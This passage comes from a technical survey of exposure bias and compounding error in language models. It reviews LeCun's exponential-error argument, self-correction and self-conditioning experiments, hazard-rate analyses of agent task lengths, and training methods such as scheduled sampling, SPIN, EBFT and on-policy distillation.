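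Adding this step to standard distillation raised the average score on six benchmarks from 65.0 to 66.4. It is unclear how much of the gain came from reducing exposure bias, because the method also gives the student more guidance from the teacher on every example. One of the larger gains, 2.6 points, came on MMBench, whose multiple-choice answers leave little room for errors to build up.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, studied long mathematical reasoning in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already trained on solutions written by a much larger teacher model. They compared the smaller model's next-token probabilities given its own reasoning so far with its probabilities given the teacher's. The KL divergence between the two grew as the reasoning got longer, and they take this as evidence that errors accumulate.

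The measurement doesn't support that conclusion on its own, because it compares predictions in two different texts without checking whether they are correct. Suppose one solution to an equation factorizes and another completes the square. By the hundredth token the two need different next words, even if both are flawless, so a perfect reasoner's predictions would show the same growing divergence. The teacher's predictions also diverged more with length in the same test. The team attributes this to teachers becoming unreliable on student text, but it could equally be because the two solutions use different methods.

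The student models in the 2026 studies have at most 4 billion parameters, so these studies do not repeat the older tests on a large current model. Arora and colleagues' method would be hard to apply to the strongest models because it needs an oracle with better probabilities than the model being tested. The comparison of continuations by He and colleagues would be easier to repeat on a large model, since it needs only human text and a way to score the results. With prefixes of thousands of tokens, it could show whether the small loss they found at 100 words stays small.

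## Do current models recover from their own mistakes in long outputs?

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in a debate at New York University that language models that write one token after another are "doomed". Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

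which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. A Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, preserves the thread in which LeCun set this out. Training can make e smaller, he wrote, but it cannot eliminate the problem.

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of containing a fatal error, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37 percent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. For a 100,000-token answer, roughly the length of a novel, to have a 50 percent chance of being correct, the error rate per token, e, must satisfy (1 − e)^100,000 = 0.5. So e ≈ ln 2 / 100,000, or about 7 errors per million tokens.

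This differs from the effect in the imitation-learning theorems, though people often call it compounding error too. LeCun's per-token error rate e is constant, so the expected number of wrong tokens is n × e, which grows linearly with length. His formula gives a bleak result because it assumes that a single wrong token ruins the whole output. The chance of making no mistakes shrinks exponentially with length even for a learner that recovers immediately from each one.

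### How much depends on the assumptions

The formula assumes that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step and that the model never corrects itself, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

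The formula can hold even if errors are not fully independent. The chance of a flawless text is always the product of the terms 1 − e_t, where e_t is the chance of an error at token t given no earlier errors. What happens after the first error does not affect this product. But the formula fails if errors cluster in certain answers. Suppose the average error rate is 0.001 per token, but all the errors fall in one answer out of ten, where the rate is 0.01. Nine out of ten answers are then flawless at any length, whereas the formula predicts that only one in 22,000 would be flawless at 10,000 tokens.

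The assumption that errors cannot be repaired matters more. If a model repairs a share c of its errors before they affect the result, its effective error rate is e × (1 − c). A model that repairs 90 percent of its errors can make about 70 per million tokens, rather than 7, and still have an even chance of success over 100,000 tokens. The probability of success still declines exponentially with length, but at a tenth of the rate. The blog post *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) likewise accepts LeCun's algebra and treats whether unrecoverable, independent errors exist as the empirical question.

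### Can a model take back a token?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that learning to recover from mistakes is not an obvious benefit of practice for language models. A drifting car can steer back to a position covered by the expert's recordings, but a language model can only append text. Once it has named Sydney as the capital of Australia, every later prefix contains that claim, so the model can never get back to a prefix the expert would have written. This argument doesn't apply to models that can backtrack, such as those using the backspace in a method called SequenceMatch.

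A model that names the wrong capital of Australia can correct itself by writing "no, it's Canberra". The mistake stays in the text, but a reader who wanted to know the capital loses almost nothing. Recoverability measures lost reward, and a model can limit that loss without returning to the expert's prefixes.

The reply that models can correct their own mistakes is strongest when only the end result counts. If a model makes a mistake in its rough work and corrects it before giving its final answer, the mistake only adds a few extra tokens. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can go back and edit the file, even though it can only append to the transcript.

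The model also needs to have learned to make corrections. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, suspect that models learn this poorly from ordinary text. Writers who notice an error usually delete it, so a published article rarely contains a wrong sentence followed by its correction.

### Training on mistakes and corrections

In Part 2.2 of that series, Ye and colleagues tested the effect of adding such corrections. Their data were computer-generated math word problems with step-by-step solutions. The typical mistake was to start calculating a quantity before working out the others it depended on. They trained some models on correct solutions only. For others, they inserted wrong steps at random into the solutions, each followed immediately by a marker meaning "go back" and then a correct step. The marker deletes nothing, so the wrong step stays in the prefix, as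 it would in any text a model writes.

On some of the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 78 percent to about 94 percent when each solution step in the training data had a 50 percent chance of containing an inserted error. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the model trained with errors saw fewer problems. Training on errors did not teach the model to imitate them. When the chance of an inserted error was 20 percent, the trained model went back to correct itself less than 0.3 times per problem on average.

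Noticing mistakes was much easier than fixing them. Even in models trained only on correct solutions, a small detector using the model's internal activations could predict whether the next quantity was ready to calculate with 99 percent accuracy overall, but it caught only about 60 percent of the model's actual mistakes. Using the detector to send the model back for another try raised the model's accuracy only from 78 to 80 percent.

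The timing of the correction data also mattered. LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, did not teach a model pretrained on error-free data to correct itself. Full fine-tuning did, but it took about as much computing as pretraining on the corrections.

These experiments used ordinary next-token training, with no practice on the model's own outputs and no reward. A model can therefore learn to recover by imitation if the data include examples of recovery, which weakens the case for reinforcement learning as the only route. But the problems were synthetic, the mistakes were nearly all of one kind, and a program supplied a perfect correction every time. Ye and colleagues did find a substitute that is easier to produce and worked nearly as well: they inserted a later step of the solution too early and treated it as a mistake.

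### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

Sinha and colleagues tested error propagation more directly on newer models. To study how reliably a model carries out a plan, they supplied both the plan and the knowledge needed to follow it. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. Each turn, the user named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result.

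The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. When they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, their success dropped quickly. Even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs with no mistakes fell below half within 15 turns.

Larger models lasted for more turns even where smaller ones were already nearly perfect on the first. Rearranging LeCun's formula shows why tiny differences in accuracy matter. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of a flawless run falls to s after

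H = ln s / ln p

steps. With s = 0.5, raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent extends the run from 69 steps to 693. Sinha and colleagues thus use the same algebra as LeCun to argue for further scaling.

But p fell as the conversation went on. The team measured this turn by turn, counting a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Either the longer context or the model's own earlier errors caused the drop.

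To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, smaller models still did worse than on the first turn, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This is good evidence for the mechanism behind compounding error, because the conversation length stayed the same and only the correctness of the earlier answers changed.

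Earlier wrong answers probably lead to more wrong answers because language models continue patterns in their context, the same ability that lets them learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (Ding, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) had reported something similar in the older CodeGen models, which were 7 to 200 times more likely to make a certain type of error when the existing code already contained it. This correlation is weaker evidence than the rewritten histories because the files came from real projects and may have differed in other ways.

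This is consistent with the self-recovery He and colleagues found, because they accepted any sensible continuation, whereas a running total has only one correct value.

Making models larger solved only part of the problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 if their history was correct, but lost accuracy when that history contained errors. Larger models were, if anything, more susceptible to those errors.

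### What thinking changes

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and are usually trained to do so with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. When Sinha and colleagues switched on thinking mode in Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not eliminate self-conditioning.

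Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for the improvement. Reinforcement learning may make a model pursue success instead of continuing whatever pattern it sees. The model may also approach each turn afresh because the software removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the context. Two findings support the second explanation. The models' reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers, and hiding all but the most recent turns reduced self-conditioning in a model without thinking. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

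It also shows only that old errors stopped causing new ones, not that models can find and repair them. Neither of the study's main measures gives credit for such repairs. One counts a run as failed after any mistake. The other checks the change since the previous total, so a model that corrected an old error would fail that turn. Penalizing corrections is unlikely to explain the self-conditioning result, since models without thinking could not add more than about six numbers at once and so could hardly have recomputed a total from 100 turns.

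Sinha and colleagues asked models to check their previous total and recalculate it if necessary, but this did not get them to fix their errors reliably. Gemma 3 models that wrote out their reasoning improved at first, but their performance collapsed once the checks had filled their context. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and they often overthought the check or made arithmetic mistakes during it.

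Even so, thinking let models do far more work in one answer. The team measured how many words a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 failed beyond a handful when it answered directly, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 handled more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps. These are 2025 models and the sums are simple, but the result shows how low the effective error rate could already be on a suitable task.

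Sinha and colleagues also examined failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20 percent of the failures on GAIA, 33 percent on WebShop and 48 percent on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating a failed action. The collection contained only failures, so it can't show how often agents make such mistakes and then recover.

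### A wrong number that stays wrong

An error can also persist without causing new ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, on a 400-step ledger task. At each step the model processed a record, checked whether the record's code had appeared before, and wrote the number of records so far. In 20 runs on each of two machines, the model never got this count wrong by itself.

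Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs the model continued from the false number and never corrected it. Every later count was therefore wrong, but each would be marked right under Sinha and colleagues' turn-by-turn measure, because the model correctly added one to the previous count.

When an outside correction added the last valid count to each new message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. The model could therefore use a correct count when given one, but it did not recount the records in its context, though it could have. These results come from a single compressed 8-billion-parameter model without thinking. For such a model, a tool that stores the current state may help more than training it to recover.

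### Does the failure rate rise along a task?

Repeating such experiments on large agents is difficult, so some researchers look for signs of recovery in how often agents finish tasks of different lengths. These completion rates depend on the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next step given success so far. If errors compound, the hazard rate should rise along the task. If errors are independent and never repaired, it stays constant. Recovery can make it fall if the agent gets better at catching mistakes as it proceeds. If the agent repairs a fixed share of errors throughout, the rate is lower but still constant.

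A rising error rate doesn't prove that errors compound, because later steps can be harder whether or not the model has made earlier mistakes. In Serval's ledger task, errors in recognizing repeated codes became about six times as frequent after step 200. But the later steps were harder because the model had more codes to confuse and the longest gaps between a code and its repeat occurred only late in the task. The miss rate didn't rise for repeats at short distances.

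The largest public dataset on agents and task length comes from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard rate fitted these data roughly as well as METR's own curve. Each agent would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square its chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

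The model predicts that an agent reaches 80 percent success on tasks 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that dataset, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks that an agent must all pass, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human success fell more slowly on long tasks, perhaps because people were better at correcting themselves.

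METR's figures have grown much larger since then. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. If each model's hazard rate were constant, a rise from one hour to 16 would mean that the rate had fallen sixteenfold. This is consistent with LeCun's formula, since e may keep shrinking, but his pessimism about long outputs looks much less justified. The time horizon doesn't show whether newer models make fewer mistakes or repair more of them.

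### Falling, rising or impossible to tell

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = exp[−(t/s)^k]

where s sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if k = 1, rises if k is larger and falls if it is smaller. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the rate drops by about 24 percent each time the elapsed task length doubles. On its face, this suggests that agents recover, though less well than people do.

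A simpler explanation, which Ord had raised in a footnote in 2025, is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 160 minutes. The hazard rate within each task is constant. Overall, the agent succeeds on 58 percent of 20-minute tasks and 36 percent of 80-minute tasks. A constant rate for all tasks would have predicted only 12 percent at 80 minutes, so the rate seems to fall. This happens because almost all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy half, even though the agent never recovers from a mistake.

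Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that under a standard model of varying task difficulty, a Weibull curve with k below 1 can arise from tasks whose own hazard rates fall, stay constant or rise. The same is true of METR's usual curve when it declines gradually enough. Data on average success at each task length therefore cannot distinguish between these three cases, however much of it is collected.

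Repeated attempts at the same task provide the missing information. In Zhao's model, if k now describes the hazard within a task, the chance that two attempts at a task of length t both succeed equals the chance that one attempt succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t. For a 30-minute task, this means:

| Failure rate within the task | k | Two successes at 30 minutes are as likely as one success at |
|---|---|---|
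| Falls | 0.6 | 95 minutes |
| Constant | 1 | 60 minutes |
| Rises | 2 | 42 minutes |

Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs. None of the main analyses gave a 95 percent interval that contained only falling rates. In METR's older data release, the intervals for the five strongest models, including o3 and GPT-5, contained only rising rates. Runs launched together may share technical faults and so agree for reasons unrelated to the task, but these intervals still contained only rising rates when Zhao compared only runs from different batches.

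Results from the newer release are less consistent. Only three of the five leading models that allowed the same comparison showed a rising hazard rate. When Zhao kept only tasks whose human completion time METR had measured rather than estimated, none of the ten leading models did. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. The second assumption is doubtful, because a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent. The hazard rate would then seem to rise even if no mistake led to another.

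Zhao's preprint therefore removes the best statistical evidence for recovery without establishing that errors compound. To test whether agents recover or their errors compound, Zhao proposes giving them the same task cut off at several lengths, running each version repeatedly and inserting errors during the runs. This design would combine the controlled histories of Sinha and colleagues with the realistic tasks that METR uses.

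## Does practice on the model's own outputs help when there is no reward?

RLHF gives a model practice on its own outputs and also shows it which outputs people prefer, so its advantage over SFT could come from either. Training the model on its own outputs with only SFT's demonstrations, and no reward or preference data, removes the second explanation. If exposure bias is the main problem with SFT, it should still do better than SFT.

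It is hard to decide what the model should learn from its own text. Demonstrations show how people continued human-written text, but not how a person would continue a model's error, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Swamy and colleagues point out that sampling from a model can't create information that the data lack. Practice without a reward therefore needs a substitute for the expert who would have corrected the model.

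### Scheduled sampling

The method of Bengio and colleagues uses the original human text as the substitute. At each position in a training example, it works as follows:

1. With probability ε, the true token goes into the prefix. Otherwise, the model's own guess goes in.
2. The model predicts the next token from this partly self-written prefix.
3. The loss compares that prediction with the next token of the original example, whatever the prefix now contains.

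ε starts near 1 and falls on a fixed schedule, so the model trains more on its own predictions as they improve.

Bengio and colleagues tested this on a network that captions photographs. Its score on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions, rose from 89.5 to 92.1. In one of two controls, they replaced the model's guesses with random words. This gave about half of the full gain on CIDEr, for a score of 90.9, and about a fifth of the gain on BLEU-4, another overlap measure. Part of the benefit therefore came from adding noise to the prefix rather than from exposure to the model's own mistakes.

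In the other control, the model always received its own guesses during training, as it would in use. This completely removes the mismatch between training and use, but CIDEr fell to 49.7. Bengio and colleagues explain that a model struggles to learn the task this way.

The third step of the method is also a problem. Suppose the human caption is "a dog sleeping on a couch" and the model predicts "couch" as the second word. The target for the third word is still "sleeping", so the model learns to write "a couch sleeping". In DAgger, the expert would have shown how to continue after "a couch".

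Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that more data does not fix this. For sequences of two tokens, with P for the data and Q for the model, the objective is

KL(P(x₁) ‖ Q(x₁)) + ε × E_P[KL(P(x₂ | x₁) ‖ Q(x₂ | x₁))] + (1 − ε) × E_Q[KL(P(x₂) ‖ Q(x₂ | x₁))]

E_P averages over first tokens from the data, and E_Q over first tokens from the model. When ε is 1, the first two terms are ordinary next-token training. In the last term, the model has replaced the first token, so the target second token is unrelated to it. The best prediction in that case is P(x₂), how often each token comes second overall.

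For example, suppose half the data is "salt pepper" and half is "bread butter". With enough data, teacher forcing learns to write "pepper" after "salt" every time. With ε at 0.5, the best model under scheduled sampling follows "salt" with "pepper" 75 percent of the time and "butter" 25 percent. As ε approaches 0, the split approaches 50–50, where the second word doesn't depend on the first.

Statisticians call such a method inconsistent because it would not learn the true distribution even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Huszár suggests that the method pushes a network toward tracking its position in the sentence and producing words that are common at that position. Such a network would recover from any mistake, because its next word would not depend on the words it had already written.

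The caption network nevertheless helped win a 2015 competition. Huszár speculates that training stopped before the network reached the bad solution. *Professor Forcing* (2016) accepts the objection but notes that scheduled sampling improves some tasks. It proposes also training a second network to judge the generator's output.

Huszár's proof applies to the choice of target, and leaves open whether practice would help if something could judge the model's own text correctly.

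### Comparing the model's text with the demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning learns a reward function from the expert's demonstrations. The model writes responses to the same prompts as the expert, and the reward function learns to score the expert's responses above the model's. The model then trains to raise its score, and the two steps repeat. Unlike the next token in a demonstration, this reward can apply to any text, including text that follows a mistake.

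In 2024, Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues, and separately Sun and van der Schaar, applied this idea to language models. Swamy and colleagues cite both among interactive methods that have outperformed ordinary SFT. But these methods change the prefixes and also replace the token-by-token loss with a score for the model's outputs, so a better result than SFT doesn't show which change was responsible. The judge can also learn superficial differences, such as typical length, and training then goes toward removing those.

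SequenceMatch, which Chris Cundy and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2023, also compares the model's sequences with those in the data, and it adds a backspace action that deletes the last token. A model that has written "Sydney" can delete it and return to a prefix that a person would have written. Cundy and Ermon reported that their method produced better text than ordinary training, but they changed the loss and the available actions as well as the source of the prefixes, so the result doesn't show how much the change of prefixes helped.

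SPIN, which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no separate judge. It treats each demonstration as the preferred response and the model's own response as the rejected one, then applies a loss designed for learning from human preferences. Swamy and colleagues proved that when the loss is linear and the responses come from the current model, SPIN's expected gradient is the same as SFT's.

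SPIN's gradient contains the SFT gradient plus a term for the model's own responses. That term is the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over responses y drawn from π itself, where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the model's parameters. It works out to zero:

Σ π(y | x) × ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, so the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over the model's own samples, is 0. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2. The derivative of the sampled answer's log-probability with respect to the probability of "yes" is 1/0.8 = 1.25 when the model samples "yes" and −1/0.2 = −5 when it samples "no", so the average is 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5 = 0. Swamy and colleagues compare this to REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for every response, which doesn't change the model on average.

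The theorem holds regardless of how well the model can fit the data. The extra term is random noise in any single batch but has no effect over many batches. Practice on the model's own outputs therefore achieves nothing in this case, because the method treats every output alike.

SPIN normally uses a logistic loss, which gives more weight to pairs where the model still favors its own response over the demonstration. With unequal weights, the extra term no longer cancels, so the theorem doesn't rule out a benefit from SPIN in practice. But the theorem does mean that any benefit must come from the weighting or other departures from the idealized version, not from sampling alone.

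### Energy-Based Fine-Tuning

The most detailed recent test of learning from demonstrations alone comes from Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*. Their method, Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT), judges the model's text by how closely its internal representation resembles that of a reference text from the training data. One training step works as follows:

1. Take a prefix from a reference text, and let the model write several continuations of eight tokens each.
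2. Run these continuations and the reference text's own continuation through a frozen copy of the original model. Record the activations at three depths as a list of numbers, called features.
3. Give each continuation a reward based on the features.
4. Use REINFORCE to make high-scoring continuations more probable.

If φ(y) is the feature list of the reference continuation and φ(ŷ_j) that of the model's j-th continuation out of n, the basic reward is

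r_j = 2 φ(ŷ_j) · φ(y) − [2 / (n − 1)] × Σ φ(ŷ_j) · φ(ŷ_k)

where the sum runs over the model's other continuations k. The dot products measure similarity. The first term rewards similarity to the reference text, and the second penalizes similarity to the model's other attempts, so that the model doesn't settle on one safe continuation. In the experiments the team also rescaled the features so that a few directions did not dominate.

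The team compared EBFT with SFT and with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the reward. Here the check was whether the code passed all its unit tests. With each method, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for two passes over 100,000 programming questions with reference solutions. The table gives each method's best results. "One try" and "16 tries" are the shares of problems solved at least once in that many sampled attempts. Log loss measures how well the model predicts held-out reference solutions, and lower is better.

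| Training | Most probable answer | One try | 16 tries | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 42.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| SFT | 48.3% | 45.5% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| RLVR | 53.5% | 51.0% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| RLVR after one pass of SFT | 52.4% | 52.9% | 74.9% | 0.389 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 51.0% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

EBFT thus roughly matched RLVR without running any tests on the model's code. It also worked on raw Python from GitHub, which had no tests to supply a reward, with a one-try score of 52.4 percent compared with 46.7 percent for SFT. In runs with larger Qwen2.5 models, up to 7 billion parameters, EBFT still improved on the untrained model.

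The team also trained Llama-3.2-1B to translate, using BLEU as the reward for RLVR. On COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, EBFT scored 0.725, SFT 0.717 and RLVR 0.697. But on BLEU, RLVR that started from an SFT model did best on single translations. How EBFT compares with RLVR on translation therefore depends partly on whether the test uses the metric that RLVR was trained on.

The team's blog post, *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), presents these gains as progress on compounding error, but some of EBFT's advantage in writing code could come from better prediction in general. The log loss in the table measures how well a model predicts the reference code given prefixes from that same code, so exposure bias doesn't affect it. EBFT still had a lower loss than SFT (0.207 against 0.289), even though SFT trains directly to minimize it.

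Jelassi and colleagues think this happens because the rescaled feature loss approximates ordinary log loss over short sequences when the model is already close to the data. They also report that the model's feature statistics stayed closer to those of the reference solutions over completions much longer than eight tokens. Since the model practiced on at most eight of its own tokens at a time, the improvement on long outputs can't come from practice on long prefixes it wrote itself.

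The comparison with SFT uses the same starting model, data and number of passes, but each EBFT update takes more computing time because it involves generating continuations. The two methods also differ in both their loss and their prefixes. A cleaner test would apply the feature loss to continuations from another model, or give SFT the same computing time.

### On-policy distillation

When the expert is a model, it can supply the missing answers. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues proposed on-policy distillation for language models in 2023, and Thinking Machines Lab described its own version in 2025. The procedure resembles DAgger with a teacher model in place of the human expert. The student first writes a response. Training treats that response as fixed text and, at every prefix, moves the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. The updated student then writes new responses.

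The teacher gives probabilities for words that could follow the student's prefix, such as "a couch", which avoids Huszár's objection to scheduled sampling. DAgger's linear guarantee still depends on the expert being able to recover from the student's mistakes. This procedure also trains only on fresh responses, while DAgger trains on a growing collection that includes old ones.

Comparisons with SFT usually change two other things as well. SFT on a teacher's responses shows the student one sampled token at each position, while on-policy distillation can show the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. On-policy distillation also commonly uses reverse KL, whereas SFT minimizes forward KL. With T for the teacher's probabilities and S for the student's, the two measures at one prefix are

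forward KL = Σ T(token) × log[T(token) / S(token)]

reverse KL = Σ S(token) × log[S(token) / T(token)]

Forward KL is large when the student neglects something the teacher might write, and reverse KL when the student writes something the teacher wouldn't. Suppose a teacher splits its probability evenly between "start" and "begin", leaving 0.1 percent for a nonsense word, and consider two students:

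| Student | "start" | "begin" | Nonsense word | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| B | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 1.30 | 0.60 |

Forward KL favors student A, which writes nonsense a fifth of the time but uses both good words, while reverse KL favors student B, which is repetitive but rarely wrong. Both measures are zero for a perfect copy of the teacher, so the choice between them matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly.

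Switching to reverse KL could therefore improve a student's text even if exposure bias did no harm. Huszár argued similarly in 2015 that models trained by maximum likelihood produce poor samples because of the direction of the KL divergence, which makes a model cover everything in the data even if that means sometimes writing things that never occur there.

### Separating the prefixes from the loss

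Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied these choices separately. They distilled Llama 3.1 8B teachers into Llama 3.2 1B students and, in a second set of runs, Qwen2.5 7B teachers into 1.5B students. They trained on responses generated by either the teacher or the student, and paired each source with both forward and reverse KL. Every run gave the student the teacher's full token probabilities and lasted 150 training steps.

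On three tasks in medicine, science and arithmetic, the best average accuracy was almost the same whether the student wrote the responses (72 percent) or the teacher did (73 percent). The choice of KL divergence mattered more. Forward KL gave 71 to 73 percent in every configuration, while reverse KL gave 35 to 72 percent, depending on the learning rate and who wrote the responses.

In the test, every student had to continue its own text, and students trained only on the teacher's text did this as well as the others. This is strong evidence that exposure bias matters little on these tasks. But the teachers' responses averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, so errors had little room to build up.

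The gradients help explain why reverse KL depended more on the prefixes. For forward KL, the training signal on each token's score is S(token) − T(token), which always lies between −1 and 1 and is nonzero wherever the two models disagree. For reverse KL it is

S(token) × (log[S(token) / T(token)] − reverse KL)

A token's contribution to reverse KL nearly vanishes when the student almost never writes that token, even if the teacher favors it. The contribution can be very large when the student often writes a token that the teacher considers nearly impossible. Reverse KL therefore mainly corrects what the student already does, so it works best on text that reflects the student's own habits.

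Piskorz and colleagues tested this by generating training responses from blends of teacher and student, including blends that exaggerated the tendencies of one or the other. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, accuracy with forward KL stayed above 80 percent for every blend. With reverse KL, accuracy varied widely, and at the lower learning rate it improved as the responses became more like the student's.

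Practice did help when the problems became harder. The students had trained on three-number puzzles. On four-number puzzles, those that had practiced on their own responses scored 10 to 15 percent higher than the others, with either form of KL. Exposure bias could explain this if harder problems lead students into less familiar prefixes, but the team didn't measure whether they do. The advantage also didn't reliably last through a further stage of RLVR, in which some students trained on teacher-written responses started near zero and finished highest.

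In one experiment by Piskorz and colleagues with longer responses (the teacher's averaged 622 tokens), practice on the student's own outputs combined with reverse KL gave the best score on a mathematics test. They call this result suggestive because they ran each condition only once. Their student models had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

A second study shows that exposure bias can fall without practice on the model's own outputs. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) trained students only on teacher-written prefixes. They measured exposure bias as the student's average divergence from the teacher on student-written prefixes minus the same average on teacher-written prefixes. Adding a loss on single sampled tokens to the usual loss on full probabilities made the student fit the teacher slightly worse on the teacher's text, but it reduced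 exposure bias by more than enough to compensate, and benchmark scores rose.

The team's explanation is that some positions need an exact token, while at others several tokens would do. A wrong plus sign can ruin a derivation, but "great" in place of "excellent" does no harm. Training on sampled tokens concentrates the student's probability on the teacher's choice, which helps where the token must be exact. Training on the teacher's full probabilities preserves variety elsewhere. The team reports better results than on-policy methods with 9.7 times less training compute.

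This is puzzling because with forward KL the two losses have the same optimum given unlimited data. The team points out that limited data and limited student capacity can still make them lead to different models. If so, some of the apparent need for practice may come from the difficulty of fitting small students to finite data.

### Teachers on unfamiliar ground

DAgger assumes that the expert knows what to do in any state the learner reaches. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests this assumption for teacher models in mathematics. The teacher had to finish solutions that a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student had started. As the student's part got longer, the teacher's accuracy dropped quickly toward the student's.

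Some drop is inevitable because a teacher given the student's complete solution has nothing left to write. But the drop is fast, which suggests that the teacher often fails to recover from the student's early mistakes. In imitation-learning theory, this means μ is large, so DAgger's guarantee is weak here even though the mistakes do serious harm.

The same researchers trained students with feedback on only part of each response. Feedback on the first 30 percent of tokens worked as well as feedback on all of them, while feedback on the last 30 percent taught the student very little. This fits poorly with the usual argument about exposure bias, which is that practice should matter most late in a response, where the student's text has drifted furthest from the teacher's. By that point, the teacher can give little useful feedback.

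The proposed remedy gives less weight to tokens that come after the student and teacher have diverged. With a 4-billion-parameter student and a larger Qwen3 teacher, standard on-policy distillation raised accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 21.4 to 48.0 percent, and the weighted version reached 49.7 percent. On-policy distillation can therefore work well despite the unreliable late feedback. But the 21.4 percent is the student's accuracy before distillation, so we can't tell from this gain how SFT would have compared.

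*Backtracking When It Strays*, by Wang and colleagues, calls the teacher's difficulty "reversed exposure bias". The student writes a solution while the teacher checks whether each step is probable enough, with a lower threshold where several next steps seem reasonable. When a step falls below the threshold, the method goes back to the last safe point and the teacher writes a correction from there. The training text keeps the student's mistake and adds the correction after it, so the student sees an example of recovery. The paper reports an average gain of about 3 percent on reasoning tasks.

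That method ends in ordinary supervised training on the combined text, so the loss can stay the same as in SFT. The student's mistakes matter because they determine which corrections the data should contain.

On-policy distillation can fail for reasons other than exposure bias. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), students trained with one teacher that had a new skill and another that had new facts. The share of exactly correct responses rose from near zero to above 95 percent in all four models tested when the task needed the skill, but never exceeded about 30 percent when it needed the facts. The students practiced on their own text in both cases, so exposure bias can't explain the difference.

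### Where reverse KL helps and hurts

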